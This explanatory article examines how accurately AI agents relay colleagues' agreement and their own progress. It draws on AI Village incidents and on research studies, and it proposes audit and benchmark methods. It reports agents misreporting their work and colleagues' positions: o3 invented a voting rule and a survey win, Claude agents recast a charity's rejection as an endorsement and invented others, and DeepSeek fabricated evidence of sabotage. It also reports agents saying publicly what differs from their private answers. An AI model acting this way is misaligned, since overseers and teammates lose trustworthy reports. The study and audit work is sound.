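# How truthfully AI agents report agreement and progress to one another

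## What agents tell each other about agreement and progress

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. It may search the web, edit files, run programs or write to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines a multi-agent system as a set of such agents working together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses one for research, and programmers use others to write software.

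Agents on a team seldom watch each other work. They rely on messages to learn that another agent has finished a piece of code or accepted a plan, or that the whole group agrees. If a message is false, the team may build on work that hasn't been done or an agreement that doesn't exist. The people who supervise the team often have only the same messages to go by.

### How agents work together

A language model responds only to the text in its context window, which has a maximum length. Each agent has its own context window, which includes what another agent has read, tried or decided only if someone writes it down and sends it.

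Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work, and subagents, which do the work and report back. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent plans the search and starts several subagents, which each send back a condensed version of their findings. Little information passes between them. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a manual for programmers, an ordinary subagent starts without the orchestrator's conversation and has to rely on the prompt for any file paths or decisions it needs. It sends back only its final message, not its intermediate results, and the orchestrator may summarise that message again for the user. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a subagent reads a full order history, and the main agent receives 50 to 100 tokens of it, a few dozen words.

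Agents can also work as peers. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams for Claude Code, its programming agent. One session leads, but all members write to each other through mailboxes and take jobs from a shared task list. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which 27 agents have their own virtual computers and talk in a group chat. Separate workspaces are common in programming too. Claude Code subagents can each edit their own copy of a project, which prevents them from interfering with each other's work but also hides their changes from one another until they submit them.

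According to *Facts Without Rules* (2026), an agent may write a summary for the next agent, forward a transcript to a separate summariser, store the transcript word for word in shared memory, or draft a report for some audience. Only word-for-word storage is sure to keep what another agent wrote.

Agents also lose information about their own past. When a conversation grows too long, the software replaces most of it with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. Agents in the AI Village update a memory file after 40 actions and condense it when it gets too long. Kozobarich found that conclusions outlast the doubts that came with them. For example, a note such as "I verified before reporting" stays in the file after the agent can no longer tell how thorough the check was.

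Limits and conditions seem especially easy to lose in compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than instructions about what to build. In a case from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary kept the task of deleting promotional emails but lost the user's condition, and the agent deleted ten emails without approval. Both findings concern users' instructions, but a colleague's condition on a plan is the same sort of text and may well be lost too.

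In practice, an orchestrator acts on its subagents' reports, because reading everything they read would fill the context window that delegation is meant to save. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which this dependence is complete. A listening agent makes decisions about a world it cannot see, using only messages from four scouts. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that exploited such a position. It alone knew the map, and its partner could not check the values it passed on. It mostly reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2, small shifts that steered the partner away from the cells it wanted for itself. The set-up rewarded individual gain alongside joint performance. Most working teams keep messages, files, votes and logs that could be used to check a report, but someone has to read them.

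Software also acts on agents' reports. When a member of a Claude Code team marks a task as completed, the program releases the tasks that were waiting for it. Unless the user has set up a check, this can happen without anyone looking at the work. Anthropic also warns that members sometimes finish a task but fail to mark it as completed, which keeps the tasks that depend on it blocked.

### Three kinds of report

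A progress report is an agent's statement about work, usually its own. "The refund tests pass" is true if the tests exist, the agent has run them on the current version of the code, and they passed. "Done" is harder to judge because it depends on a standard of completion, which open-ended tasks often lack. Kozobarich saw Village agents declare a task complete without going back to its purpose. An agent reporting on its own work at least has evidence that others lack, namely the results of its actions, until compaction removes them from its context.

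A relayed position is one agent's report to a third party of the view another agent has expressed on a proposal. The report is true if it matches the latest view that the other agent expressed on the same version of the proposal, including any conditions.

This definition excludes private judgement because it can differ greatly from what an agent expresses. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model judge a case separately, then showed each copy scripted, ambiguous comments from supposed peers and asked for a public decision. Copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, chose correctly 77% of the time in private and 29% in public. An agent that relayed those public decisions would have reported every position accurately but misled anyone who wanted to know what the copies had judged alone. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) describes the opposite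 gap, in which agents exposed to a persistent false claim came to accept it in their private answers but rarely endorsed it in the discussion.

Whether an agent's report that "we agree" is true depends on each member's position and on the team's rule for combining those positions, so the same messages can make the report true in one team and false in another. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes consensus as nobody disagreeing or, better, everybody explicitly agreeing, which are different tests. Under a rule of explicit consent, the report is true if every member has accepted the same version of the proposal and every condition holds. Under a no-objection rule, it is true if no member has refused and all of them had notice and time to answer. Under a majority rule, more than half must have accepted.

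Real agreement between agents does not mean their answer is correct, either. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found premature consensus in 71% of failed debates between agents and in 20% of successful ones. They studied how the debates went but did not score any reports of the outcome.

### Four positions, and how each becomes “agreed”

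An agent accepts a proposal when it agrees to it as it stands. Two agents may both report acceptance while understanding the proposal differently. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) gives instructions for detecting moments when participants use similar language, or move on without objection, but may each have a different understanding of what they agreed to.

An agent can also withdraw its acceptance. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the summaries that agents write for themselves at compaction. In one run, a named approver agreed to a renaming and then withdrew, but the agent's summary still recorded an approval. The agent that continued from the summary went ahead with the renaming in two of four replays, and in none when Chu replaced the sentence recording the approval with neutral filler. Two AI readers confirmed false authorisations, of this and other kinds,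 in only 0.1% of one small model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. These rates are for agents' notes to themselves, and their accounts of a colleague to a third party could be more or less accurate.

Conditional acceptance is agreement that depends on something else happening. An agent that says "Yes, if we add tests" has accepted the plan only with tests. A report of that agreement may omit the condition or mention it without presenting it as a requirement. In an example from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, a reviewing agent notes that a document needs security approval before it leaves the company, and that the approval is missing. The handoff note describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards, and the next agent asks for the document to be sent. Sun and colleagues chose the types of handoff themselves, so their failure rates don't show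 how often this happens unprompted. But when they restored the full description of the obstacle to the same notes, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to none.

A polite refusal is easy to misread. Agents in the AI Village built a web tool that checks who qualifies for benefits, and they offered it to nonprofits. The charity Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic, rejection. The agents counted the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful and wrote this into memory. By the end of the campaign, Kozobarich recounts, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Heifer was outside the team, but agents could misreport a teammate's refusal in the same way.

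An agent that stays silent has not yet expressed a position. It may not have read the message, it may have crashed, or it may oppose the plan. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) reports that silence counts as consent in human institutions that work by consensus, and that it has concealed the opposition of ministers who wanted to avoid blame. Software can also treat silence as consent by design. When a Claude Code teammate in planning mode asks the lead to approve its plan, the program approves it immediately in the lead's session without the lead reviewing it, though the usual permission prompts still apply to the teammate's edits. If the teammate then reported “The lead approved my plan,” the report would match the log even though the lead never took a position on the plan.

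### Accuracy, honesty and completeness

A report is accurate if it matches the facts, honest if it matches what the reporter believes, and complete if it leaves out nothing that would change its meaning. An agent that misreads a colleague's message and passes on the misreading is honest, though its report is inaccurate. If an agent makes up a colleague's consent and happens to be right, the report is accurate but still dishonest.

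Completeness is the hardest of the three to define. *Trilemma* (2026) describes a borderline case of dishonesty. Alice, a team member, had said privately that she would fail at a certain review. Another agent took on the review and told the team that it wanted to build its skill in that kind of work. In its reasoning beforehand, it called this explanation “a clean, true framing” and, shortly afterwards, “a white lie”. Omitting what Alice had said protected a confidence, so completeness cannot mean telling everything. A workable test is whether the hearer would act differently if told what was left out. Here the team would probably have divided the tasks the same way.

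### “Everyone agrees”

Suppose an orchestrator runs four agents, A, B, C and D, on a billing program and proposes to rewrite its invoice export code. Work may start once all four have explicitly consented. A replies, "I accept the plan." B replies, "I accept if we add tests for refunds." C has not answered. D, which collects the replies, tells the orchestrator, "Everyone agrees."

D is right about A. The rest of the sentence goes wrong in five places:

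- B's condition is missing, so a conditional acceptance has become a plain one.
- C's silence has become consent.
- “Everyone” includes D, which has not stated a position of its own.
- No single plan has the support of both A and B. A accepted the plan as written, B accepted a plan with refund tests, and nobody has asked A about the tests.
- D gives no basis for the claim, so the orchestrator cannot tell four clear replies from two replies and a gap.

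A looser rule would hardly help. Even if D does accept, there are only two clear acceptances out of four, which is not a majority. A no-objection rule would help only if C had let a deadline pass and B's unmet condition did not count as an objection.

The wording doesn't show whether D lied. D may have skimmed B's reply, taken silence for consent, or wanted to get the work moving, and telling these apart requires tests of intent. Even if D had written the literally accurate "A and B replied positively and nobody has objected," the orchestrator would have drawn much the same false conclusion.

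The orchestrator starts the rewrite. It assigns nobody to the refund tests, because B's original message about them never entered its context, and it stops waiting for C. It marks the approval step as complete, which may release further tasks automatically. It also tells the user and the other agents that the team is unanimous, and that claim can influence the agents in turn. Kozobarich writes that in the AI Village, convergence among several agents “begins to feel like evidence”. If C later refuses, the orchestrator will mistake this for a change of mind. If B asks about the tests again, the orchestrator will treat the request as a new demand. D could have prevented this with a slightly longer report: “A accepts. B accepts only if we add refund tests, and nobody has added them. C has not answered. I accept.”

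## Checking a claimed agreement against the record

Anyone with access to a team's messages can check a claim such as "everyone agrees" in six steps, none of which requires knowing whether the reporter meant to deceive.

1. Find the claim. Copy its exact words, and note when the agent made it and who received it. If several agents made the same claim, start from the earliest, since the others may have copied it.
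2. List the agents who had to agree, and find the rule for combining their answers. The rule counts only if the team had it before the votes came in.
3. Find each agent's last statement on the proposal before the claim. It must concern the same version of the proposal, and it must be the agent's own message, because a colleague's summary or a memory file may already contain the error. If an agent changes its mind later, an accurate report does not become false, nor a false one accurate.
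4. Establish what the reporter could see at that moment. A message may sit in the log without ever having reached the reporter's context window, or it may have dropped out at compaction.
5. Classify the error. The reporter may have dropped a condition, counted silence as consent, turned a refusal into approval, left out a member, relied on an acceptance that the agent had since withdrawn, or made up an answer that nobody gave.
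6. Trace who acted on the claim: who repeated it, who saved it to memory, and what work started because of it.

In the billing example, step 3 is enough to disprove D's report that everyone agrees. Step 4 rules out one excuse, that D never received B's condition, because D was collecting the replies.

### Where the cases come from

All the cases below come from the AI Village, where anyone can replay the agents' chat, screens and reasoning. AI Digest, the group that runs the Village, also publishes staff articles and short histories written by a Claude model. The AI-written histories also need checking. According to AI Digest's timeline for October 2025, the agents emailed more than 50 charities and received "zero responses", but *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a staff article by Tekofsky, describes two replies from one of those charities.

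Cases like these can establish that agents misreport agreement and show how it happened, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast interview from mid-2025, the project's founder Adam Binksmith said his team finds incidents by watching, by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about the logs, and by relying on viewers to spot the funny moments. Nobody writes up the times an agent relays a colleague's view correctly, so there is no total from which to calculate a rate. Binksmith's impression, which was not based on a count, was that the misbehaviour he had seen was "fairly isolated".

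The Village also differs from most working teams. Its agents read the same group chat, which should make misreports easier to catch than under an orchestrator. But its goals are open-ended and run for weeks, and strangers drop in to help or to make trouble. Even if someone measured a rate of misreporting there, it might not carry over to a team writing billing software.

### The leadership vote, June 2025

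Four agents worked in the Village in June 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. They were organising a public reading of a story the Village's agents had written. o3 had appointed itself operations lead and gradually become the group's leader. Visitors in the chat suggested a vote on whether to keep o3 as leader, and the agents held one.

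o3 announced that it would stay. Under the stated rules, it explained, an agent that missed the deadline counted as a vote for the current leader. As Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution, there were no stated rules. Opus 4 had voted for a new leader and 3.7 Sonnet for keeping o3. Gemini was stuck in a computer session and did not vote in time, and o3 apparently did not vote either. That makes one vote each way and two agents silent. Plenty of organisations would leave the incumbent in place after a tie, so o3 might have kept the job under a rule the agents had chosen. They had not chosen any, and o3 presented its invention as something already settled.

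The agents also surveyed the event's attendees about who should lead. When users asked for the result, o3, which had not looked at the responses, said it had won. 3.7 Sonnet did look and, in Tekofsky's account, found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3.

AI Digest's history of that week, though written by a model, is more specific about what the nine wanted. It records nine votes for rotating leadership on Day 79 of the Village (19 June), with the rest split among individual leaders. So the nine voted against o3 as permanent leader, but not necessarily against o3 taking a turn, and the rota that followed gave it one after 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Gemini. Quoting "9 out of 13 against o3" without the wording of the question therefore slightly simplifies their position.

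In the agents' vote, o3 counted silence as consent. In the survey, it made up an answer. We know from step 4 that o3 had not opened the responses, so it cannot have misread them. The false survey result did little damage because 3.7 Sonnet corrected it before the team had based any work on it. o3 gave up the post and drew up the rota itself.

### The charity's rejection, October 2025

The rejection that the agents turned into an endorsement came from Heifer International during the Village's poverty goal, which began on 20 October 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 built the benefits tool, the Claude agents emailed charities about it, and only Heifer answered. One Heifer representative wrote to Opus 4.1 and another to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Tekofsky describes both replies as explicit rejections.

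The earliest false claim is in Sonnet 4.5's message to its colleagues, which said that Heifer had "declined" the tool and also that Heifer had "validated" it. In the reasoning it wrote beforehand, Sonnet 4.5 noted that Heifer had politely declined but had engaged with the email, and concluded that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". Although the message included the refusal, only the approval was passed on.

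Only Heifer had to agree here, so step 2 is trivial, and step 3 just requires reading two letters. Step 4 is more interesting because the agents who spread the claim had access to different evidence.

| Agent | What it had to go on | What it told outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Its own rejection letter | Heifer found the tool "valuable", and a senior director had tested it |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Its own rejection letter and Sonnet 4.5's message | Heifer had validated the tool and was "deploying globally" |
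| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Colleagues' messages | Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and one or two other charities were joining |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Colleagues' messages | Heifer had pointed out the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| GPT-5 | Colleagues' messages | Similar claims about Heifer, and invented endorsements, in seven emails |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Colleagues' messages | Nothing false, in seven emails |

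Haiku 4.5 and 3.7 Sonnet could have taken the word "validated" from Sonnet 4.5 in good faith, though it came with the word "declined". The two rejections don't support the rest of what they wrote. Opus 4.1 has less of an excuse, because its memory file held both Sonnet 4.5's claim of "social proof" and a note of the rejection that Opus 4.1 itself had received. The software included this file in every prompt, so Opus 4.1 had the contradicting evidence in its context each time it wrote an email.

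Sonnet 4.5's misreport probably explains why the October claims were about Heifer, but it does not explain why they grew. In November the agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts, and this time no colleague had sent them a misleading message. Most of the Claude agents still started with accurate emails, then began adding invented claims after five or ten. Haiku 4.5, for example, wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game.

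In step 6, the harm turns out to be smaller than the wording suggests. The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails across the two campaigns, but only a few dozen reached a person because the agents had made up most of the addresses. AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited email. The effect lasted longer inside the team because, as Kozobarich found, the note in memory listed the endorsement as essential to all later outreach.

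### A real vote on invented evidence, March 2026

The o3 and Heifer cases involve models from 2025, but there are also cases involving newer models. The clearest record comes from a game in which AI Digest told the agents to expect deceit.

AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) reproduces the rules that a staff member posted on 5 March. Twelve agents were to build a computer game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a one had to smuggle references to eggs into the code. An agent could call a meeting if three others agreed. The agents then had five minutes to discuss suspects and vote. A majority vote removed the suspect for the rest of the day, and a tie removed nobody. The team had this voting rule before it voted, unlike in June 2025.

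On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 accused GPT-5 of sabotage. According to Tekofsky, in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, technical problems had kept GPT-5 quiet the day before, and the others had grown wary of it. DeepSeek then examined a badly indented script of GPT-5's and announced that it contained a hidden pattern. Kozobarich explains that DeepSeek assigned the letters E and G to the irregular spaces and read the resulting string, EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, as a concealed signature. The spaces encoded nothing. The other agents voted GPT-5 out unanimously, and it apologised. The agents revealed their roles at the end of each day, which showed that GPT-5 was not a saboteur on any day.

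The claim "the team agreed to remove GPT-5" is true by the six steps. A rule existed, the members voted under it, and nobody dissented. But DeepSeek's account of a colleague's work was false, and a check that stops at the vote will miss that. The script was in the shared code, so the voters could have examined the spaces, but neither Tekofsky nor Kozobarich mentions any agent that did. A unanimous vote of this kind may reflect only one agent's reading, which the others endorsed without checking.

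The game's rules primed the agents to look for traitors and gave them five minutes to decide, so the episode is poor evidence that agents at ordinary work would accuse each other. It is better evidence that a confident accusation, backed by something that looks like technical proof, can persuade a whole team, since the rules didn't require the other agents to accept DeepSeek's accusation.

Two other moments in the same game show where an audit of this kind can fail. Claude Code, another agent in the Village, had a technical failure, and the team voted it out. The next day a staff member explained that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Anyone who later checked the accusation against that memory file would wrongly find it confirmed.

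The other moment came on the last day, 13 March, when the team repeatedly declared a "perfect defense" while an egg was still in the code. Claude Opus 4.6 had drawn the egg with numerical style settings, which the team's scanner for suspicious words could not detect, and revealed it only at the closing discussion. Under the rules, saboteurs had to conceal themselves, so the chat would presumably have contained no objection for an auditor to find. Step 3 recovers only what agents expressed, so it would miss anything an agent had reason to withhold.

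### The refusal that went to two people out of three, August 2026

A case from August 2026 is closer to ordinary work, since the rules of the exercise didn't require anyone to deceive. The pseudonymous blogger floomf2653 describes it in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, linking each step to the Village's replay but warning that the times may be off by a few minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed mana, the currency of the prediction market site Manifold, and the loan was due on 7 August. Claude Opus 4.5 was relaying messages between Opus 4.6 and several Manifold users. On the afternoon of 6 August, shortly after someone broke into Opus 4.6's account, a user called crthpl asked Opus 4.5 to have Opus 4.6 send all its mana to the creditor. Opus 4.5 passed the request to Opus 4.6 in the group chat and told a second user, aydi, about it. Opus 4.6 replied that it would not do this "based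 on a relayed message" and gave an address where crthpl could email it directly.

Opus 4.5 passed this answer on to crthpl and to a third user, eternal, but did not tell aydi. Every message Opus 4.5 had sent was accurate at the time, but aydi's conversation with it still ended with the request and gave no sign that there had been an answer.

The gap then misled Opus 4.5, the agent that had created it. The next morning, Opus 4.5 opened its conversation with aydi and found a message of its own urging a payment that the team now remembered resisting. It did not recall writing the message and suspected that someone had hacked it. GLM-5.2, which was responsible for the other agents' well-being that week, accepted the explanation, and three of the agents drafted a public post describing an impersonation. floomf2653 corrected them by comparing the times of the messages.

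GLM-5.2 also seems to have misreported Opus 4.6's position. At 3:12 p.m. on the 6th, crthpl wrote to Opus 4.6 through the site. Four minutes later, GLM-5.2 warned in the group chat that this was "the SAME demand you already refused". But Opus 4.6 had objected to acting on a relayed request, and this one came directly from crthpl, though not through the email address Opus 4.6 had given. Agents can leave out conditions when they report a refusal, just as they can with an acceptance, and this makes the refusal sound firmer than it was.

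Opus 4.6 had not yet decided against paying. On the morning of the 6th, it was reasoning about selling its holdings, even at a loss, to meet the deadline. Forty minutes after GLM-5.2's warning, it changed a line in its memory to say that it should ignore all pressure from the "loan campaign". The next day it declared that it would send the creditor nothing, even if somebody gave it the full sum. floomf2653 argues that GLM-5.2's framing helped cause this change. The order of events is consistent with that, but the break-in and a stream of messages from creditors and onlookers could also explain it, and one case isn't enough to separate these explanations. If floomf2653 is right, GLM-5.2's misreport of Opus 4.6's position became true because Opus 4.6 read it.

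### Who corrected the claims

The survey result was the only one of these false claims that another agent corrected. 3.7 Sonnet opened the responses and corrected it. 3.7 Sonnet had voted to keep o3, so the correction went against its own preference. Claude Opus 4 had done something similar a few days before the event, when the team believed that nobody had signed up. It checked the form and found eight replies, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). In both cases the agent checked a source outside the conversation that contained a number, and no other agent disputed what it found.

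The agents did much worse with a mailing list that never existed. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that o3 invented a list of 93 contacts during preparations for the same event and told 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. 3.7 Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with a matching name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, although several humans repeatedly told them there were none. At one point o3 reported digital fingerprints for the missing files. The four agents' matching memories and the file's title all came from one remark by o3. Evidence produced because of a claim can't support it, which is another reason to start from the earliest version.

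During the sabotage game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 let slip in a routine update that it had rolled a one. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out at once, Sonnet 4.5 denied it, and Opus 4.6 produced the time-stamped logs. Sonnet 4.5 answered that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Denial was a fair move for a saboteur, but Kozobarich found the other agents' reactions surprising: some could not find the message, several began to doubt the logs, and Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information". In June 2025, o3 had given way once 3.7 Sonnet counted the votes, but this time a time-stamped record was not enough to settle the matter.

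A claimed agreement is easier to check when the positions are easy to find and count. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* describes another election the Village held, in January 2026. GPT-5 prepared a ballot form but never sent it out, so the agents voted in the group chat. Three candidates tied with nine approvals each, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff by seven votes to one. Each vote was a message the whole team could see, so any agent that doubted the result could count the votes itself.

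## Measuring whether agents report their colleagues' views accurately

In an experiment, unlike in the AI Village cases, the researcher knows how many positions there were to report. Few experiments directly test how accurately agents relay each other's positions. Most published studies measure related things, such as whether agents change their own views during a discussion, whether a fact survives several handovers, or how often a group ends in agreement. These studies are still useful for designing a direct test and guessing where agents would fail it.

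### How to test a reporter

The test needs a team, a proposal, and one agent (the reporter) that tells an outsider where everyone stands.

1. Fix the positions. Give each agent a position and a reason for holding it, so that some accept, some accept on a condition, some refuse and some stay silent. Change the mix from run to run, or a reporter can do well by guessing the usual outcome.
2. Let the group talk through the channels it would use at work, then freeze the transcript.
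3. Ask the reporter for each colleague's position by name, including any condition. Ask separately for the message it would send to an orchestrator, since an agent that fills in a form correctly may still write "everyone agrees".
4. Score every report against the colleague's last public statement. The reporter must name the right colleague and the right version of the proposal, and must present a condition as a requirement.
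5. If a language model does the scoring, have people label a sample of the same reports without seeing the model's labels, and compare the two.

Agents don't always keep the position they are given. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a yes-or-no stance on a contested question, and human annotators found that the agents' responses matched the assigned stance 98% of the time. But *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gave agents the answers that real people had held before a discussion, and only 34.6% of the agents in one mode and 17.1% in another kept theirs to the end. So the answer key has to come from the transcript rather than from the starting positions the experimenter wrote. A colleague that changes its mind halfway through is a good test item because the reporter has to notice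 the change.

A test of relayed positions should also accept "has not answered" as the correct report when a colleague has been silent. *MP-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents in conversations among several people, scores the naming of speakers separately, and a test of relayed positions should do the same. However, for questions about the conversation, its LLM judge is instructed to count "not enough information" as wrong. That is reasonable when the conversation contains an answer to every question, but when a colleague has been silent, the same rule would reward a reporter for inventing a reply.

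Researchers can find out why a report is wrong by freezing the transcript. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 negotiations between pairs of agents, froze each transcript, and then asked questions about it while changing one thing at a time. One comparison changed whether the transcript's reader was a negotiator or an uninvolved analyst. The negotiators identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time and the analysts 53.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A test of whether agents relay positions accurately can use the same comparison. If a fresh agent reads the transcript correctly and the reporter does not, the colleague's message was clear enough, and the error comes from something specific to the reporter, such as its own interest in the plan or a message missing from its context.

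### Public positions and private answers

Step 4 scores reports only against public statements, as the definition of a relayed position requires. Someone who relies on a report may still want to know how often private answers differ.

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between agents' private and public answers in conversations between two copies of the same model. The pair discussed a yes-or-no decision for five rounds: whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. At each turn, the agent first answered off the record, after being promised that its partner would never see the answer, and then spoke publicly. Only the public statement entered the conversation. The prompts did not tell the agents to agree, persuade or win.

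In some runs the researchers gave one agent a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a grant that depended on the partner's goodwill. That agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed in 39.9% of turns with such a reason, compared with 2.8% without one. Extra background that strengthened the agent's own role produced a gap of only 0.5%, so longer prompts don't explain the increase. In one promotion discussion, the agent explained off the record that it had publicly sided with the committee to honour its sponsor's influence, although "the evidence [for promotion] remains insufficient".

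The 40% is an average over ten models that behaved very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's two decisions differed in more than 90% of turns under pressure, GPT-5.4's in 60% to 67%, and Claude Opus 4.6's in 9.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's differed in 30.7% when the pressure came from a past favour and never when it came from future dependence. These figures compare each agent's own two decisions. Nobody asked the agents to report a colleague's view, and the off-the-record answers don't necessarily show that anyone's view had changed.

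The opposite gap, private acceptance without public endorsement, was also large in *Believed but Not Said*. When three of ten agents kept asserting a false answer over 16 rounds, the others gave that answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Agents that had privately adopted the false answer often ignored the claim in the discussion or hedged about it. Agents that still held the true answer publicly rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns. The study measured changes of view and public stance, but again no reports of other agents' positions. A language model assigned the labels, and only a second model checked the private ones, agreeing on 87.5% of a sample.

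In the two studies, public statements exaggerated agreement under social pressure and understated it under repetition, so discounting public agreement by a fixed amount would not reliably estimate private agreement. Silence and hedging are especially hard to interpret, since in *Believed but Not Said* they came from agents on both sides of the question.

Private answers don't directly reveal a model's beliefs, either. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the private answers in their study as a second output for a different audience. Reports should therefore still be checked against the public position, with the private answer recorded in a separate column. If B publicly accepts a plan but D reports a refusal because it guesses that B privately objects, D has misreported B even if the guess is right. D could instead write that B accepted but seemed reluctant, which tells the orchestrator what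 B said and makes clear that the reluctance is D's guess.

### Why overall accuracy hides false agreement

The share of correct reports is the obvious summary of the labels, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. In an invented example, a reporter describes 200 positions over many runs. It wrongly marks conditional acceptances, refusals and silences as accepted, and it wrongly marks two real acceptances as something else.

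| Actual public position | Number | Reported as accepted | Reported correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptance | 120 | 118 | 118 |
| Conditional acceptance | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Refusal or silence | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 144 | 172 |

The reporter's accuracy is 172/200, or 86%. But it claimed plain acceptance for 26 of the 80 colleagues who had not plainly accepted, a false-agreement rate of 32.5%. For conditional acceptances alone, the rate is 40%.

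An orchestrator sees only the report, so the relevant measure for it is the share of reported acceptances that are false. Of the 144 positions that the reporter called acceptances, 26 (18%) were not.

Accuracy looks good here partly because most colleagues accepted. An agent that read nothing and always wrote "accepted" would score 60%. If the team had instead given 160 acceptances, 25 conditional acceptances and 15 refusals or silences, and the reporter made each kind of mistake at the same rate, its accuracy would rise to about 92%. It would still report 32.5% of non-acceptances as acceptances. The share of non-acceptances reported as acceptances is therefore better for comparing reporters, provided the mix of conditions, refusals and silences stays the same. An orchestrator can use the share of reported acceptances that are false to judge how far to trust a particular "yes", but only for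 teams with a similar mix of positions.

A missed acceptance leads to an unnecessary question, while a falsely reported one may start work that nobody approved. A good test would also separate refusals from silences, since a reporter that handles refusals well could still treat every silence as consent, and readers could not tell this from the 6 out of 30.

Small samples also make the false-agreement rate imprecise. For 26 out of 80, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 23% to 43%, assuming the reports are independent. Reports from the same conversation are not independent, because a single confusing message can make them all inaccurate. Measuring the rate precisely requires many separate conversations containing conditions and refusals, and adding more acceptances does not help.

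### Checking the judge

Scoring thousands of reports by hand is slow, so researchers usually use an LLM judge. The judge can make mistakes, and reports about colleagues are easy to misjudge. For example, "B says the tests are unnecessary" may be an accurate report of what B said, even if B is wrong. A judge that looks only for false statements about the tests will penalize the reporter for B's mistake.

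Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, documents this mistake in his own work. Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A judge then checked each agent's output against six facts. When the agents could read all of each other's outputs, the share of facts that the judge flagged as contradicted rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which made it look as if the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates.

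Rodrigues had three judges from different companies relabel the saved outputs, separating wrong values that an agent asserted itself from those it attributed to another source. The increase in asserted errors disappeared (estimate −0.02, with an interval that included zero). Of the 50 outputs by the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to someone else and one gave the correct destination. Rodrigues withdrew the earlier claim of contamination.

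This is also one of the few results about how agents report what colleagues told them, and it is encouraging. The agents mostly kept a colleague's claim separate from their own. However, they had been instructed to flag discrepancies explicitly, and the label shows only that the output attributed the value to another source, not necessarily the right teammate. These outputs have no human labels yet, and with a different model, Llama, 2 of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong destination.

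Even a fairly good judge may be too imprecise for counting false agreements. Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that the LLM judges in *AgentCollabBench* agreed with human annotators 84.4% to 89.3% of the time. At that rate, a judge labelling 200 positions would disagree with humans on 21 to 31 of them, about as many as the 26 false agreements in the example. If the judge tends to read conditional answers as acceptances, it will make the same mistake as the reporter and mark the false report as correct. The human-labelled sample should therefore include many conditional answers and silences, and the comparison should give an agreement rate for each kind of position.

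Human annotators' labels need checking too. In the study by Wan and colleagues, annotators agreed much less about which facts were critical to an issue (0.541) than about which stance an agent had taken (0.947). Classifying positions seems closer to the easier task of labelling stances. Telling a requirement from a wish takes finer judgement, so at least two annotators should label those cases.

### How well agents read each other

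An agent has to understand a colleague's position before it can report it accurately. The negotiations run by Li and colleagues come closest to testing this understanding directly. Each pair of agents had to settle five issues, and each agent had a private table showing how many points every issue was worth to it. After the negotiation, the researchers asked each agent for its partner's priorities. The agents identified the top priority 51.2% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing, but were still wrong almost half the time. These were reports about another agent, but they were made to the experimenter and concerned hidden preferences. In half of the conditions, the negotiators were also allowed to misrepresent their priorities, so a wrong answer was not necessarily a misreading.

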